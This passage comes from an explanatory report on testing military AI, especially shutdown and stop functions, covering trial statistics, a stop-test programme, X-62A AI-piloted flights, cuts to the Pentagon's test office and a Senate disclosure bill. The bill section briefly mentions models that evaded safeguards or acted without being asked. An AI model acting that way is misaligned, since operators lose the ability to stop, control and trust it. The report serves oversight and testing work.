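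Even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is not especially safe for software used at scale. In a campaign like the one in Iran, with 13,000 targets, it would mean about 13 failures.

### Why the result may not hold in war

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble actual use. Running 30 scenarios 100 times each gives 3,000 trials, but if the scenario decides the outcome, only 30 of them are independent. The upper limit is then about 10%, not 0.1%.

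*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko et al., 2025) describes AI as brittle because its performance can fall sharply in circumstances outside its training data, even when a person would consider the difference irrelevant. A targeting model trained on vehicles in forests may misidentify them in a desert. Repeated tuning can make this worse. If engineers keep adjusting a weapon until it does well on European test ranges, it may get worse in places that its training data covered but nobody tested.

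A small share of missions in unfamiliar conditions can account for most of a system's failures. Suppose a system fails once in 1,000 trials in clear weather and once in 20 in smoke. If a tenth of its missions are in smoke, its overall failure rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or 0.59%, nearly six times the rate in clear-weather tests.

An enemy will look for inputs that make the system fail. If one input pattern in 10,000 defeats a system, 3,000 random trials have a 74% chance of missing it, but an adversary who discovers the pattern can use it every time. Testing therefore needs people who try to break the system. Their findings can't be converted into a failure rate, because a clever attacker may later succeed where they failed.

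Updates also weaken old evidence, as the M16's new propellant did. The 3,000 clean trials were run on one version of the system. Most of that evidence still applies after an update that changes only the colour of a menu, but very little applies after one that replaces the language model. To repeat 3,000 trials within 30 days, testers would have to run 100 a day. That is easy when a computer can mark the answers, but if each trial takes a crew 15 minutes, 100 trials would take 25 hours, which is more than one crew could do in a day.

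### A test programme for the stop

A stop function is easier to test than the whole system because it does one thing and the result is clear. No published military rule clearly requires every test in this table, but most of the tests are based on past accidents.

| Test | What testers do | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Worst moment | Order the stop when harm is closest, such as just before a munition's last chance to turn away | The stop takes effect in the time available |
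| Cut link | Jam the uplink, the downlink and then both, at each stage of a mission | The vehicle follows its current emergency plan and has enough fuel for it |
| False data | Feed in a false position, a frozen picture and a forged stop command | The system reaches a safe state and rejects the forgery |
| Tired operators | Introduce a fault late in an ordinary crew's long shift, without warning | The crew notices and stops the system in time |
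| Fallback | Leave the system off for two days | The unit meets a minimum standard without it |
| Restart | Turn it on again with old orders still queued | It carries out none of them without fresh approval |
| Update | Repeat the relevant tests after every change | Results are no worse than before |

Testers should record every stopping time, because an average can hide failures. For example, an operator may have 20 seconds to stop a system. If nine stops in ten take 12 seconds and the tenth takes 30, the average of 13.8 seconds is within that limit, but one stop in ten comes too late.

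The test with tired operators is the most expensive. Fifty-nine successful stops would show that crews are late less than 5% of the time. Testers might manage this in a few weeks by introducing a fault on every shift, but crews would then expect faults and watch for them. If testers introduce a fault on only one shift in five, they need about 300 shifts. They can use the shifts without faults to measure how often crews stop a healthy system by mistake.

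Some failures appear only when several conditions occur together. The Reaper that ran out of fuel had both an outdated emergency route and a jammed downlink, and either alone might have been harmless. Six conditions that can each be present or absent give 64 combinations. Combinatorial testing, which DOT&E's manual encourages, can cover every pair of settings in as few as six runs, although those runs may miss a failure that needs three conditions at once.

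Repeating these tests every month is more practical if the stop is separate from the model. A switch that cuts off a model's access should work the same way with any model, so automatic checks may be enough. But the operators' part of the tests needs new trials with a real crew for each new model, because each one makes unfamiliar mistakes.

### Machine-learning pilots with people aboard

The X-62A, a modified F-16 also called VISTA, lets testers try risky software with someone on board who can switch it off. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the Air Force Test Pilot School used it to test machine-learning pilots, some of them in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Two human pilots were on board to monitor the aircraft and switch between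 AI agents, and they never had to take over.

According to Edwards Air Force Base, where the programme is based, machine learning was historically prohibited in such flying because of high risk and the lack of independent control. On the X-62A, the safety pilots could disengage the AI independently.

Twenty-one flights without a pilot takeover are encouraging, but the 95% upper limit on the takeover rate is still 13% per flight. Even that limit is optimistic, because it assumes 21 tests of the same system, and the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the test program. No dangerous failure occurred, so the flights did not test how quickly the pilots would react to one.

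Simulation could provide far more trials, but DARPA (2023) reported some differences between simulated and live results after the first flights. The head of the test pilot school said there was not yet a way to certify an aircraft flown by machine learning (Breaking Defense, 2024).

In May 2024 the Secretary of the Air Force rode in the X-62A while AI flew it. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* describes later flights in which engineers used the aircraft to test run-time assurance. This kind of protection matters more when no pilot is aboard. The first two prototypes of the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which flew in August and October 2025, have no cockpit, so anyone who needs to stop one has to do it by radio or rely on its onboard systems.

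### The test office after the cuts

In May 2025 Secretary Hegseth ordered deep cuts to DOT&E. CBS News quotes his memo as calling much of the office's work "redundant" and "nonessential". He expected to save more than $300 million a year.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes streamlined some processes but left the office less able to oversee tests. Remaining staff said that they had to take on more programmes, some outside their expertise, and that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. Staff also lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped.

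Civilian posts at DOT&E fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then recovered to 45 by January 2026, according to GAO's tables. Other accounts put the starting number at 118 or 126, but also give 30 after the cuts. The number of programmes DOT&E oversees also fell, from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. That works out at about three programmes per civilian post before the cuts, nearly six just after them and just under four by January. These figures leave out military staff and contractors. The shorter list of programmes also means less oversight.

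Newer projects may receive the least attention. Only 15 of roughly 110 projects on a fast-track route for prototypes were on DOT&E's list in February 2026, according to a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026) that draws on GAO's findings. Staff feared that the armed services could use that route to avoid operational tests. Congress has since required the Secretary to request enough money for DOT&E to do its job, and in June the office was reviewing its workload.

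Outsiders can now see less of the test results. DOT&E completed its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in March, but by 31 July all its public annual reports had disappeared from its website. Terrill (2026) reports in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that two senior Democrats in Congress demanded an explanation. Publication matters for shutdown because test reports describe faults that manufacturers have little reason to disclose. For example, people learned from a Pentagon tester's report that a headset cord could start a Fire Scout's self-destruct countdown.

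The Department's central AI office also has gaps. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that GAO found the office's responsible AI division had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Department's responsible AI plan were unfinished. The office has since become the Super Intelligence Office, under a presidential order to replace the term "artificial intelligence". *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office's website now names only two leaders and that spokespeople would not confirm who runs the Maven programme, which other units need to know in an emergency.

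### Thirty days and a waiver board

The Department of War's January 2026 AI strategy makes testing more urgent but treats it partly as an obstacle. It calls for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of public release (Department of War, 2026). It also lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to eliminate, and creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law. Hegseth said in a speech that such barriers are "now treated as operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

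The board cannot waive DOT&E's legal role in approving full production, but it can presumably waive much of the detailed test policy, including rules on which tests to repeat after an update. The strategy also orders a budget review of exercises that "do not meaningfully incorporate AI", so a commander might reasonably hesitate to schedule two days without AI to test the fallback, even though the unit would learn a lot about how much it depends on AI.

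Other parts of the strategy would help with control. The strategy requires systems built from replaceable components, which should make it easier to remove a bad model or return to an old one. It also orders officials to measure how quickly projects deploy AI, and they could also measure how quickly each project can stop its AI.

Kane and Chaudhry support removing outdated barriers but argue that hurried evaluation defeats its own purpose. They say operators learn to distrust a model whose failures nobody has mapped, and then work around it. They also criticise the June presidential memorandum for demanding assurance without naming an office to provide it or funding the work. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* likewise calls weak evaluation and benchmarking the core problem in the Department's rapid adoption of AI.

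*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill that would give the Department more information about the models it buys. The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, from Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, would mainly cover companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. These companies would have to report serious security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours of discovery. They would have to report important weaknesses or worrying behaviour within seven days of discovering that the problem is material. Their disclosures would include cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without being asked. At least every 90 days, they would certify that their submissions were still accurate.

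These reports could help testers decide what to examine, but seven days is slow in a war. At the pace of the Iran campaign, US forces would strike about 2,400 targets in that time. A model that the Department updates monthly could also go through three versions during a 90-day certificate. The bill had not become law when the senators promoted it in October. It would not replace the Department's own tests, because a supplier often cannot see how a model behaves on a classified network.

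### Is it better to field first and test later?

There are serious arguments for fielding military AI quickly. The January strategy argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". If a tool would help troops spot incoming drones, some troops may die while testing continues. Real use also produces evidence that no test range can match. At 340 targets a day, a fault that affects one target in 1,000 would appear about once every three days.

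The Pentagon's first AI chief argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that testing can no longer be "one and done". He suggests that units could have their own qualified AI testers, since software can't always go back to a central facility during a war. That would work well for monthly updates, provided the testers didn't answer to the officer who wanted the update.

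Faults that occur in use are discovered only if someone notices and records them. It is obvious when a drone misses its target, but a strike on a wrongly chosen building may look successful. The first evidence of a fault can also be a disaster, as it was at the school in Minab.

Advocates of testing should account for the lives lost to delay. Suppose a new tool would save two lives a month, but may have a hidden fault that would kill 30 people before anyone traced it. Three months of testing would find the fault, but six people the tool could have saved would die in that time. Testing only the shutdown mechanism and the fallback would take two weeks, during which one such person would die, and would limit deaths from the fault to five.

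| Choice | Expected deaths if a fault is 10% likely | If it is 30% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Field at once | 3 | 9 |
| Test everything for three months | 6 | 6 |
| Test the stop for two weeks, then field | 1.5 | 2.5 |

With these numbers, deploying quickly is better than testing fully when faults are unlikely, and testing the stop first is better than either. This assumes people will notice the fault early enough for the stop to limit the damage. That is plausible for software that warns of drones, because users can compare its warnings with what they see. It is much less plausible for a weapon that could kill a hundred people the first time it fails, so such a weapon needs the longer tests before anyone uses it.

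Testing can also be made faster without making it weaker. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) recommends putting operators alongside developers early, when changes are cheaper. In December 2025, GAO similarly proposed involving testers earlier and testing in repeated short rounds. The Department fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations but had carried out none by August 2026, according to the letter from Senator Warren's office.

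The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank that wants the Department to accept more risk in order to adopt AI faster, still argues for modernising testing rather than severely weakening it. Computers can run thousands of trials of a model overnight, but they can't show whether a tired crew will notice that the model is wrong and shut it down. War on the Rocks (2025) warns that cutting human testers before automated tools are reliable could leave the armed forces with neither.
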